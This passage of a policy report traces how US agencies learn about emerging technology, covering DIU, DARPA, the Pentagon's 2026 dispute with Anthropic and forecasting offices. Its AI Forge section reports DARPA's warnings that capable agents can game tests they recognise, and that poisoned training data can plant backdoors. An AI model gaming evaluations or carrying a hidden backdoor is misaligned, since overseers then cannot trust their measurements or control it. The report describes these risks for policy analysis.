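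Many technologies drop out before any company writes those five pages, because DIU publishes a problem only after someone in the military has noticed it and DIU has confirmed that a commercial market could solve it. A military partner usually has to be able to pay as well, since these partners supplied more than 90% of the money for DIU's prototypes. The founders of the imaginary submarine sensor company could have read all 27 problems DIU posted in 2024 and found none to answer.

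The company must also want to reply. A firm with plenty of customers may not bother, and one whose engineers object to military work may refuse on principle. DIU's staff learn something about such firms by talking to industry between competitions, as they did for years before the Hybrid Space project. But that knowledge exists only in a few people's memories, and DIU can't tell from the number of proposals it receives which firms chose not to apply.

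Buying can still warn the Pentagon about its adversaries. In one DIU project, four prototypes used commercial data to track malicious activity in cyberspace, and three of them led to production contracts with US Cyber Command. The purchases did not give the Pentagon a better view of what its suppliers were inventing.

### What the frontier AI contracts showed

The Pentagon bought access to frontier AI through a different office, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. In June and July 2025 that office made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The agreements were large by DIU's standards but small for the companies. Spread over two years, $200 million is $25 million a quarter, and Anthropic spent more than 200 times that on computing in the second quarter of 2026. Unlike In-Q-Tel's start-ups, none of the four companies needed the government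 as a first customer.

The fullest public description of what such an agreement lets officials see comes from a lawsuit. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out undisputed facts about Anthropic's work for the government. Defense and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models dedicated to national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency also gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. This partly fixed the problem Sullivan had described, since a frontier developer could now support classified projects.

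Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model, the department and the cloud companies that host the model test its security and run evaluations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, and it can't see the prompts that officials use after approval. So the Pentagon can learn things about Claude that Anthropic does not know, such as how it handles military work.

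Customers also learn about a product through ordinary use. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of their requests. They were using the general commercial version, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with them to change what it would do.

All of this knowledge concerns finished models. Anthropic hands over a model for deployment, and the model does not change after that. The Pentagon gets a better one only when the company has trained a replacement and decided to supply it. Before then, the company's own employees may already be using the replacement, a practice known as internal deployment, and the testing the court described would not show officials what it can do. The Pentagon also learns little about how a model came to behave as it does. Michael called Claude a "black box", and the government's lawyers later conceded that it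 was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model of its kind. No lawsuit has made public comparable detail about the other three agreements.

### Google leaves Project Maven

A supplier can also stop selling. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, used machine learning to pick out objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the technology. After the press reported Google's role in March 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter and some resigned. In June the company told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It then published AI principles that ruled out building weapons, while promising to continue other work for the military. Palantir later became Maven's best-known supplier.

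The Pentagon had to replace a contractor, and it lost a working relationship with one of the world's leading AI companies in a sensitive area. It probably lost little insight into the technology, though, because Google's researchers published so much. A year earlier they had described the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in a public paper. The same break would do more damage today, because the leading companies keep much more of their research to themselves.

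Google took years to return to defense work. It won a share of a large Pentagon cloud contract in 2022, dropped its pledge about weapons in February 2025 and signed its AI agreement that summer.

### The break with Anthropic

Google withdrew from Pentagon work. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to stop doing business with Anthropic and to make the rest of the government stop too.

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's new AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include wording similar to "all lawful uses". At a meeting on February 24, he gave Anthropic until 5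 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, allowing up to six months for those that needed to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3. The next morning, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about a draft contract.

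The Pentagon's main argument was about who decides how the military fights. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits, and having to do so would be a serious handicap in battle. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying "our military needs full access to Anthropic's models" if they are part of its sensitive systems.

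The second argument was about trust, with Michael writing that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it can't reach a model after delivery, and the government largely gave up the claim. The government argued instead that Anthropic could secretly build its moral views into a model before delivery. This is harder to answer, because a buyer who sees only the finished product can't rule it out. But the same is true of every AI developer, and the judge found no reason in the record to think that Anthropic would do it.

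Anthropic replied that it had no technical means of enforcing its two limits and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. It did not object to the operation its executive had asked about, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

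The Pentagon got some of its most useful information from the relationship during this argument. In January, Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", including the ways they fail. He was sharing what the company's own testing had shown, which the contract did not otherwise guarantee the Pentagon would learn. But he gave it as a reason for refusing the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" and pointed out that other suppliers had never raised them. An official can easily take a technical warning for a negotiating tactic, particularly when the company wants to protect a public reputation for caution.

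### Where the lawsuits stand

The Pentagon used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. They have disagreed.

In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against most of them on August 27. She found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public and had given it no chance to respond first. She also held that the company was not a supply-chain risk under the law Hegseth had cited, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. Her order set aside the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic and most of the steps other agencies had taken, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The case was still open in the federal appeals court for the western states in October, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Wilczynski and Farrell, 2026).

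The other challenge went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* has a record of the case. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation during a war, calling the potential harm a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company. On September 25 they ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the legal meaning of a supply-chain risk.

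That decision leaves the designation under the 2018 law in force. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the court had not answered by November 20. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would agree, because it has reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

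### What the government stopped seeing

The D.C. Circuit noted in its April order that the Pentagon had canceled its contracts with Anthropic and started removing Claude from its systems. The Pentagon's chief information officer had given the department 180 days to finish. Once it stops using Claude, the Pentagon has no need to test each new version before using it, so it probably lost its own regular measurements of one of the strongest families of models.

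Civilian agencies acted within days. The State, Treasury, and Health and Human Services departments cut off Claude or began to, and various offices of the Commerce Department, the parent of CAISI, removed Anthropic's products. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders. It had previously worked with Anthropic to assess whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The court's order does not specify which projects stopped, but a dispute over the terms of a military contract had affected an agency with a direct interest in dangerous capabilities. Judge Lin's March ruling restored the earlier legal position but could not require officials to start using Claude again.

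The government kept learning about frontier models after Trump's order. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos, a new model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, before letting anyone outside the company use it. It announced the model on April 7, less than six weeks after the order. News outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were using it, and Amodei met White House officials on April 17. The NSA and CAISI also test frontier models under separate arrangements.

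Officials therefore learned about Mythos because Anthropic chose to brief them, not because of the Pentagon's contract. Anthropic did this while the government was calling the company a threat to national security. Another company might have chosen not to, or might have waited for its lawyers to approve.

What happened to Anthropic may also have made suppliers less willing to speak openly with officials. A group of 38 employees of major AI companies told the California court that the government's actions would discourage open discussion of the technology's risks. Trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which had supported Anthropic in court, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling had made it less clear to contractors what could get them excluded.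 There is no public evidence yet that any company has told officials less as a result, though officials would probably not know if one had.

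## How do DARPA program managers find out what is coming?

DARPA program managers ask researchers what they can't do yet and what they would try if they had the money. This usually lets DARPA see technology sooner than In-Q-Tel can, and years before DIU, which sees products that companies are ready to sell. DARPA funded deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, about three years before the result that led industry to adopt it rapidly. But researchers talk to DARPA partly because they want its funding, and the leading AI companies no longer need its money.

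### The job

DARPA's program managers usually stay for three to five years. According to *Cloning DARPA Successfully*, in Issues in Science and Technology, each is on leave from a permanent research post at a university or company and has great freedom to find and fund technologies. The agency has no laboratories of its own. When Erica Fuchs, a scholar of technology policy, studied it for *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* (2010), it had little more than 100 people and a budget of about $3 billion.

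A manager proposes a program to the agency's leaders, writes the call for proposals, chooses the teams and can stop the work if it disappoints. Under Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, teams typically had to hit a technical target within six to nine months to stay in a program. Managers also have to persuade their director, and one told Fuchs he wanted three or four promising approaches before proposing a program, because without them "I cannot go and sell the program".

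George Heilmeier, who became director in 1975, required every proposal to answer a set of questions that people now call the Heilmeier Catechism. In Fuchs's version there are six:

1. What are the limits of current practice?
2. What is the current state of the technology?
3. What is new about these ideas?
4. How would you measure success?
5. What are the milestones and "mid-term exams"?
6. How will DARPA know you are making progress?

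The first two Heilmeier questions require every applicant to write a short survey of the field, so a manager who reads 50 proposals has read 50 experts' opinions of what is and isn't possible. But none of the six questions covers what would happen if someone else succeeded first. Later versions include who cares and what the work will cost, but they omit this too.

### How a manager gathers knowledge

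Fuchs wanted to know what DARPA program managers do day to day. Between 2006 and 2008 she held about fifty interviews with DARPA managers and office directors, university professors, and people at start-ups and large chip companies. She traced four chip technologies that one DARPA office had supported between 1992 and 2008. She also compared the researchers' publications and patents to see who had worked together, and sat in for three hours with a team trying to win its next round of DARPA funding.

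Managers first learn what the military needs from senior officers who work as liaisons in the DARPA building and from visits to bases around the country. They also ask scientists for ideas. The Defense Sciences Research Council, an advisory group, brought leading researchers together every summer to hear about military problems and suggest solutions, and smaller groups then met on particular topics and reported directly to DARPA. Managers can also call scientists directly. In the mid-1990s, one called a Nobel Prize-winning chemist to discuss carbon nanotubes, and the chemist came to a meeting two days later. The scientists at that meeting had never published or patented anything together, so nobody following their papers would have known they were talking.

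Program managers then make small grants. Jason Woo, a professor at UCLA, showed a manager a graph suggesting that adding germanium to silicon changed its electrical properties in a useful, predictable way. The graph had two points. The manager replied that "two dots don't make a program" and asked for a third, which Woo faxed the next day, and he got a small grant. The manager then asked Bernard Meyerson at IBM whether he had seen the same effect. IBM had been looking at it too, and got about $2 million.

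The manager learned from that call what one of the world's largest computer companies was working on. He also knew the founder of AmberWave, a start-up pursuing the same idea. Leading scientists tend to guard their early results, and Fuchs suggests that the manager may have been the only person who knew what all three were doing.

DARPA then required the people it funded to present their work to each other at workshops. Companies could withhold proprietary details from the other teams, but they showed those details to the program manager. This is the best access DARPA gets to a company's research, and it is a condition of the funding.

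Fuchs found that managers worked in much the same way after 2001, although Tether had changed whom they worked with. The share of DARPA's money going to university researchers fell by nearly half, and established companies often had to lead the teams. The workshops now brought competitors together. One professor complained angrily to Fuchs that the companies were "all doing the same thing". Such duplication may be a poor use of research money, but knowing about it helps anyone trying to work out where an industry is heading.

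Fuchs's study explains how managers find good ideas, but not how often they miss them. Two of its four technologies had already reached mainstream chips, and all four came from one office. In *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, Cheney and Van Atta note that many studies of the agency draw on one part of it or one period. The managers Fuchs studied mostly used what they learned to influence companies and other funders. One described going back to Intel three or four times to insist that a technology was important, until the message reached its board.

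### When the model works

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (2018), by the MIT economist Pierre Azoulay and several co-authors, including Fuchs, tries to define the "ARPA model" (DARPA was originally called ARPA). According to the paper's summary, which the essayist Gwern quotes, the model's main elements are a flexible organization and program directors with real authority to design programs, choose projects and manage them actively.

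The economists also say the approach should work for mission-driven research on technologies at the start of their "S-curve", within an inefficient innovation system. Many technologies follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a limit. In an inefficient system, good ideas go unfunded because investors and other funders overlook them or can't profit from them. A manager with a few million dollars can make a large difference in such a system, and researchers have a strong reason to explain their ideas to that manager.

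Gwern thinks managers generally can't make a technology work before its time. DARPA's first attempt at neural networks supports this. These programs learn by adjusting the connections between layers of simple units. In 1987 DARPA paid for a study of them at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The next year it began a two-year exploratory program, which it extended into a full program that lasted eight years in all. According to *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020), the networks did well at recognizing speech, military targets and sonar signals. But the computers of the time could usually train only two layers, and other methods took over in the 1990s.

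### Deep learning

DARPA tried again with a program called Deep Learning, which used networks with many layers. Alspector and Dietterich say it began in 2009, while DARPA's *Deep Learning* (2020) gives 2010. DARPA may have announced the program in 2009 and started the work in 2010.

Neural networks were still out of favor. Most had no more than two trainable layers, and researchers often preferred support vector machines, a rival method with firmer mathematical guarantees. The best evidence for deeper networks was a system that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had described in 2006. DARPA bet that extra layers would let a machine learn which features of an image or a text mattered, so that experts would not have to specify them by hand. The military wanted this because its analysts had more surveillance data than they could look at.

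DARPA gave Yann LeCun and Rob Fergus of New York University a modest $2 million over four years, according to a blog post, *Darpa's Self-Learning Software Who You Are* (2010). The agency already knew LeCun, whose lab had been one of eight participants in LAGR, an earlier DARPA project on robots that navigate by camera. It also funded teams at Stanford, Berkeley, Penn State and the University of Montreal.

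In 2012 a deep network from the University of Toronto won the annual ImageNet competition, in which programs identify objects in photographs, by a huge margin (Understanding AI, *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*). Toronto is not among the universities DARPA lists as part of its program. Google, Microsoft and Facebook were soon using deep networks throughout their businesses.

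DARPA was right about the field roughly three years before most of industry, but less right about the method. The program aimed to build systems that learned from large collections of unlabeled data and needed far fewer examples. The Toronto network ran on graphics chips and learned from 1.2 million images that people had labeled. DARPA's claim that the program produced many of the techniques behind the rise of AI is therefore generous, though many of the researchers it funded became leaders of the field.

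DARPA did not keep its lead for the military. The teams were doing basic research and published much of it in journals and at conferences, where any company or foreign government could read it. Ten years after the program began, DARPA was still writing that deep learning "will contribute" to the work of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Publishing was probably the right choice, because it let the field grow much faster than it could have in secret. But there is no public evidence that anyone in government used those three years to prepare for every country having the technology.

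The program also shows how much a manager can foresee. DARPA expected better tools for analyzing images and text, and got them, but nothing in its account suggests that anyone there expected a model that could find flaws in software.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA tested that ability directly in the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition it announced in August 2023 and ran with ARPA-H, the government's health research agency. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to give the competitors access to their models. DARPA planted flaws in real programs, so it knew how many there were to find.

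In the semifinal in August 2024, the teams together found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Seven teams advanced to the final a year later, where they found 86% and patched 68%. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, compared with one in the semifinal. The average task cost about $152. Team Atlanta, led by Georgia Tech, won the $4 million first prize.

This was close to a warning. The teams had to prove that a flaw was real by producing an input that triggered it, which is also an early step in an attack. An official who saw both sets of results would have learned that machines were improving rapidly at this and that it was already cheap.

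The results are weaker evidence about the companies' models. Each team had its own way of combining the models with conventional tools, such as programs that bombard software with random inputs until it crashes, so the scores reflect the models, the tools and the engineers' skill together. The two rounds also used different software, so part of the improvement may come from the change in tasks. Above all, the teams used only models that the companies were willing to supply to outsiders, and Anthropic announced Mythos eight months after the final.

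DARPA designed the competition to produce tools for defenders, and it did that well. The finalists agreed to release their systems for anyone to use. If DARPA had mainly wanted to measure danger, it could have given every team the same tools, changed only the model, and repeated the test with each new model release.

### AI Forge

DARPA's newest AI program puts it in direct contact with the frontier companies. AI Forge is a joint project with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research. In January 2026 its organizers held a workshop for eight leading frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies. In June they published DARPA's *AI Forge*, a document for universities that sets out the research challenges the participants had agreed on. It does not name the companies.

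There are fifteen challenges, five in each of three areas:

| Area | What it means | Examples of the challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Understanding why a model does what it does | Finding the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of steps; checking scientific results that go beyond human expertise |
| Control | Making a model reliably do what its operators intend | Containing AI agents that may not be trustworthy; designing tests that predict how an agent will behave in real use |
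| Adversarial robustness | Keeping a model working while someone attacks it | Surviving poisoned training data; defending against attackers that are themselves AI systems |

Some of this should worry officials. DARPA warns that capable agents can "game" today's tests if they learn they are being tested, and that a very small number of manipulated files in the training data can create a hidden backdoor. It advises designing containment on the assumption that the agent inside may not be trustworthy. Eight companies that build these systems helped produce the list, which makes it more credible than the same list would be from outside critics.

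But it is not early warning in the sense used here. The document doesn't identify any model that has a dangerous capability, or say how close any company is to building one. Researchers had already published on both test gaming and data poisoning. The challenges also concern AI that fails or is attacked, not how well a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The companies may have said more in private, but a room containing seven competitors is a bad place to reveal an unreleased model. The government's guests were chief AI officers, whose main job is to get their agencies using AI, so they were more likely to interpret a warning as a problem with a product.

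The economists' account of the ARPA model helps explain the choice of topics. DARPA says companies neglect these problems because they bring no immediate commercial payoff, and that kind of inefficiency suits a DARPA program. Making models more capable is no longer at the start of its S-curve and doesn't lack money, so DARPA has little reason to fund it. Because DARPA funds what companies neglect, its program managers learn least about the work most likely to produce a surprise.

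Universities will do the research. Projects will cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year, according to DARPA's request for information, which drew nearly 130 responses. In NSF's announcement, the program manager, Matthew Marge, says the companies bring models and computing power while the universities bring deep research and new talent. DARPA will learn a lot from the proposals about what universities can do, but universities now build almost none of the leading models.

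### Companies that need no grant

Some companies were already turning DARPA down when Fuchs did her interviews. Someone at an established computer maker told her that the company had "shied away from government funding" because it rarely led to anything commercial, though its research labs still took a little. A start-up founder worried that defense money would distract the company from making products.

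In AI, companies now also contribute to government research. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have put $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits into the consortium behind the Genesis Mission, a government research effort. Credits cost a company less than their face value, so the figure overstates what the companies spent. Still, it is more than the $2 billion that DARPA planned in about 2020 to spend on all its AI programs over five years.

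The method that worked with IBM is weaker when a company takes no DARPA money. In return for $2 million, Meyerson had to attend workshops and let a DARPA manager see the proprietary details. Without those conditions, a company decides what to tell DARPA and when.

Program managers never relied on contracts alone. They come from the research community and know people in it, and many of those people now work at the frontier companies. LeCun lists former students who went on to OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind, one of them as a vice president of research. Fergus co-supervised another, Wojciech Zaremba, who co-founded OpenAI. A manager who paid for research at New York University in 2010 could probably have reached several of the right people by phone a decade later.

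Such contacts are useful, and no other channel in this history could have found the chemist who turned up in two days. But a friend at a company has usually signed a confidentiality agreement and risks a career by describing an unreleased model. The friend might say that progress has been faster than people think, but a manager couldn't check that and could hardly take it to a senior official as grounds for action. Managers also leave after a few years, taking their contacts with them.

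AI Forge could make these relationships more durable. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge 2026) describes a plan in which each company provides liaisons and model credits, and DARPA helps with secure facility clearances. The clearances may matter more for warning than the research, because they would let officials share secrets with the companies. The liaisons' task, however, is to support university projects.

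Marge gave that talk to researchers in August 2026. One slide listed important new models and marked two from February, one by Anthropic and one by OpenAI, with the words "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. An official should hear about that capability early. But the list cited public web pages, and it stopped in February, although Anthropic had announced Mythos in April. A careful newspaper reader would already have known everything on the slide, though Marge may well know more than a slide cleared for public release can show.

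## How do technology-watch offices work, and why do their forecasts go out of date?

Government technology-watch offices follow new technology much as a careful newspaper reader would, but with more sources. They work from outside companies and don't need their consent, so in principle they can cover every field at once. In practice, parts of the Pentagon's longest-running catalogue of important technologies became ten years out of date, and most of its intended readers ignored it.

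### The Militarily Critical Technologies List

The Export Administration Act of 1979 required the Pentagon to identify technologies that would significantly help another country's military if American companies exported them. In 1980 the Pentagon started a program to do this and hired the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center, for the technical work. The institute divided technology into 20 sections, such as aeronautics, electronics and information security, and gave each to a working group of volunteers from government, industry and universities. Each group tried to agree on which technologies were critical and at what level of performance. It then sent its draft to about 20 Pentagon offices to check.

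The groups kept two lists. The Militarily Critical Technologies List covered technologies of near-term concern. The Developing Science and Technologies List was closer to early warning, because it was meant to forecast foreign capabilities that could surprise American forces. The whole program cost about $2 million a year.

GAO's *Defense Technologies* (2006) found both lists badly out of date. The program aimed to update everything at least every four years, but it had not updated nine of the main list's 20 sections since 1996, including those on weapons, communications and biological warfare. The auditors interviewed 19 of the offices that check the drafts. Eight said they lacked the expertise to judge them, and five never commented on them. The program counted 30 days of silence as agreement, and its officials took the shortage of comments as a sign that the process was working well.

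Export officials thought the main list was too old and too broad to help them make any decisions. The Air Force had told its staff in 1996 to use it only as a kind of dictionary. Officials at the Office of Naval Research, which funds the Navy's science, had never heard of the forecasting list.

The Pentagon then tried to fix the program. It doubled the budget to $4 million in 2007, ordered updates every two years and got 15 of the 20 sections updated in 2009. Then it cut the budget to about $1.5 million. Updates stopped in 2011, the working groups disbanded and officials took the public version off the internet, according to GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013). Four sections that experts had revised after 2009 were never published. The biological section of the forecasting list dated from 1999, four years before scientists finished sequencing the human genome.

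Officials at the Commerce and State departments told the auditors that they could license exports perfectly well without the list. But the Defense Security Service, which protected defense contractors from foreign spies, missed it. The service had used the list to describe what the spies were after, and now planned to write its own reference.

In 2015 the Pentagon asked to be released from its legal duty to keep the Militarily Critical Technologies List, which it had already stopped maintaining. The Commerce Department did not support the request because it feared that the change could complicate renewal of the whole export law, so the duty remained (DoD Inspector General, 2016). The Pentagon later began a new list covering weapons programs, technologies, manufacturing capabilities and research areas. When GAO reviewed that effort in *DOD Critical Technologies*, officials had not decided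 how to share the list with other agencies or the rest of the Pentagon.

### A method for warning

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which analyzes foreign militaries, had a similar problem. Its Technology Warning Division could not study every technology that might one day matter, so it asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, how to choose. The Council's report, *Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* (2005), proposed five steps and tried out the first three. One of its examples was a very small jet engine.

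1. Focus. Analysts ask which American capabilities the military could not afford to lose. The committee took its answers from a Pentagon strategy paper, and one of them was air superiority.
2. Identify. Analysts then take the adversary's side and look for technologies that could threaten that capability. They also list "observables", the signs that someone is developing one. Small, cheap jet engines were a candidate. Model-aircraft hobbyists could already buy them in several countries, researchers on three continents were studying them, and DARPA was trying to make them four times better.
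3. Assess. Analysts judge how easily an adversary could get the technology, how far it has come and how much harm it could do. The committee put the engines at the middle of three levels of access, meaning that an adversary would need somewhere between hundreds of dollars and a few hundred thousand. The engines could let a drone fly thousands of kilometers and help shoulder-fired missiles avoid the sensors that detect a launch.
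4. Prioritize. The division decides how much effort each technology deserves.
5. Task. The division tells intelligence collectors what to look for, in terms that someone who doesn't know the technology can follow.

To describe how far a technology had come, the committee adapted a scale that DIA had borrowed from weather forecasting.

| Stage | Meaning | The committee's example |
|---|---|---|
| Futures | A threat is possible, and analysts work out what signs to look for | Biological agents that attack aircraft fuel (between Futures and Watch) |
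| Watch | Analysts monitor publications and communications for breakthroughs | Faking GPS signals |
| Warning | Signs show that someone has built a prototype | Very small jet engines |
| Alert | A known adversary has a working capability | Jamming GPS signals |

The scale has no dates because the committee thought that predictions with dates were "almost invariably inaccurate". This was an improvement, since an analyst can report that someone has a prototype without predicting when the next stage will come. But a rating goes out of date unless somebody checks the technology again, and the committee expected some technologies to skip stages.

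The committee also thought that military leaders needed to pay immediate attention only from the Warning stage onward. That approach works much better for missiles than for AI models. A country with one prototype missile still has to build a factory and train crews, but a company that has trained a model with a dangerous capability can run thousands of copies of it almost immediately.

The method did well on drones. The National Research Council committee argued in 2005 that adversaries could field large numbers of tiny aircraft made from commercial parts and threaten American control of the air. It noted that an eleven-pound plane with a model-airplane engine had already crossed the Atlantic, steering by GPS. Hobby drones have since forced armies to rethink their tactics, particularly in Ukraine. But the members chose their examples from what they happened to know, and they put off setting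 priorities and instructing intelligence collectors, so they recommended no particular action against the threat.

National Research Council members warned that their own kind of work could go wrong by simply producing more lists, or by following a method so rigid that it would keep its users from noticing anything unexpected. They suggested confidential talks with researchers in companies, which might reveal a lot without exposing trade secrets. They also asked for a standing committee, because a temporary one had too little time to learn how the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) worked. By 2010 DIA's Defense Warning Office was sponsoring such a committee, according to the council's *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter*.

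### Forecasting without stopping

One way to keep forecasts from going out of date is to forecast continuously. DIA and the Pentagon's research office also sought advice on this, which the National Research Council gave in *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010). The committee thought that forecasters who rely on past data predict steady improvement well but miss sudden change. They also tend to consult established experts, while new technology often comes from young researchers and entrepreneurs.

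The committee wanted a system that would run continuously, take contributions from many countries and languages, and keep its old predictions so that anyone could check them. The system's eight steps begin with setting goals and choosing methods, continue through gathering and ranking signals, and end with helping officials decide what to spend and auditing the results. The committee wanted fewer surprises and more time to react to them, and did not expect the predictions to be accurate.

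There was little evidence that a persistent forecasting system would last or work. The committee looked at TechCast, which had collected volunteers' forecasts online since 1998, and at Delta Scan, a British government project. The sponsors had paid for a third system, X2, in 2007, but it had not yet produced enough data to evaluate. Popular Science had run a market where people bet play money on technological events, which had more than 37,000 users at its peak but closed after two years. A persistent system needs a long-term sponsor, and the Militarily Critical Technologies List had shown how hard one is to find.

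IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, tried to make forecasting cheaper. According to SRI, a research institute, IARPA's ForeST program tested whether a large, informed crowd could predict advances in science better than individual experts. Another program, FUSE (Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition), began in 2011 and automated much of the work.

FUSE's teams wrote programs to read huge numbers of papers and patents, in Chinese as well as English. The programs looked for signs that a new field was forming, such as a technical term spreading from one laboratory to many, or papers beginning to cite a result as established. They then had to show an analyst the evidence. To test a program without waiting years, the researchers could give it only the documents published before some past date, ask for a forecast, and compare it with what had happened.

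Kathleen McKeown's team at Columbia University ran two large experiments of this kind, using 3.8 million complete papers and 48 million bibliographic records to try to predict which scientific terms would have the most impact. The team's software did better with the full text of the papers than with titles, authors and citations alone, and best with both.

But software can detect a term only after it appears in print. At best, FUSE could alert an official to a field that a few hundred specialists already knew about. The program ended in the mid-2010s and left behind published research and software. There is no public evidence that it ever gave an official a warning that changed a decision. Dewey Murdick, who managed it, later ran a Georgetown University center that maps published science openly.

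### Documents a company has to file

The government also receives technical documents that companies would rather keep private. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office lets defense agencies inspect applications whose publication might harm national security. If an agency objects to publication, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret, normally for a year at a time, and withholds the patent. About 6,000 of these orders were in force in the early 2020s, many renewed from earlier years. The agencies can see an application soon after the inventor files it, while the public usually waits 18 months.

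Companies must also apply for a license to export sensitive products, describing the product, the customer and the intended use. The Commerce Department handled around 40,000 applications a year in the early 2020s and shared many of them with the Pentagon. In 2013 the Pentagon's export office, the Defense Technology Security Administration, had 50 engineers who reviewed such cases and talked regularly with industry. They learned about new products because they had to decide whether to allow their export.

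A company can avoid both kinds of review by not seeking a patent and not shipping anything abroad, and AI developers usually don't need to do either with a trained model. The valuable part of a model is its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Developers protect the weights by keeping them secret, whereas a patent would require them to explain publicly how their invention works. Foreign customers use the model over the internet while the weights stay on the company's servers, so the company normally doesn't need to export them.

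The Biden administration tried to change part of this in January 2025 with a rule that would have required licenses to send the weights of the most powerful unpublished models to many countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, just before companies had to comply. Even under the rule, an application would have shown officials that a company wanted to move a model, but not necessarily what the model could do. Officials learn much more from applications to export AI chips, but those cover foreign buyers of hardware, not what American developers are training at home.

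### Who acts on a warning?

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the defense secretary, reviewed a century of military surprises in *Capability Surprise* (2009). It concluded that the Pentagon had plenty of warnings and that the main problem was deciding which ones to act on. Reviews after a surprise almost always found that somebody had warned of it.

The board called cyberattacks, attacks on satellites and nuclear weapons "known" surprises, because the evidence was already clear and the country had still not prepared. The second kind of surprise lay hidden among hundreds or thousands of equally plausible threats, and no government could afford to prepare for all of them. The board left out biological weapons, which might also have counted as a known surprise, because it was concentrating on threats to military operations. In-Q-Tel had found the same gap among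 the agencies it served, which agreed that biology was important but considered it another agency's responsibility.

It recommended an office that would bring high-risk foreign capabilities to senior leaders along with options for dealing with them. This was better than another list because the office would have had to propose action. It also recommended that teams routinely play the adversary and that a separate office get countermeasures into use quickly. The Defense Science Board's later *Study on Strategic Surprise* (2019) again looked for technical capabilities that the Pentagon was not doing enough about, so the problem had evidently not been solved in those ten years.

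The Office of Net Assessment was probably the Pentagon's closest equivalent to a permanent reader of long-range forecasts. From 1973, this small office compared American military power with that of other countries, looking 20 to 30 years ahead. According to CNAS (2025), a defense think tank, its analysts concluded in the 1990s that China meant to challenge the American-led order, while most of Washington expected China to become a partner. The forecast was impressive, but it concerned China's intentions more than any particular technology.

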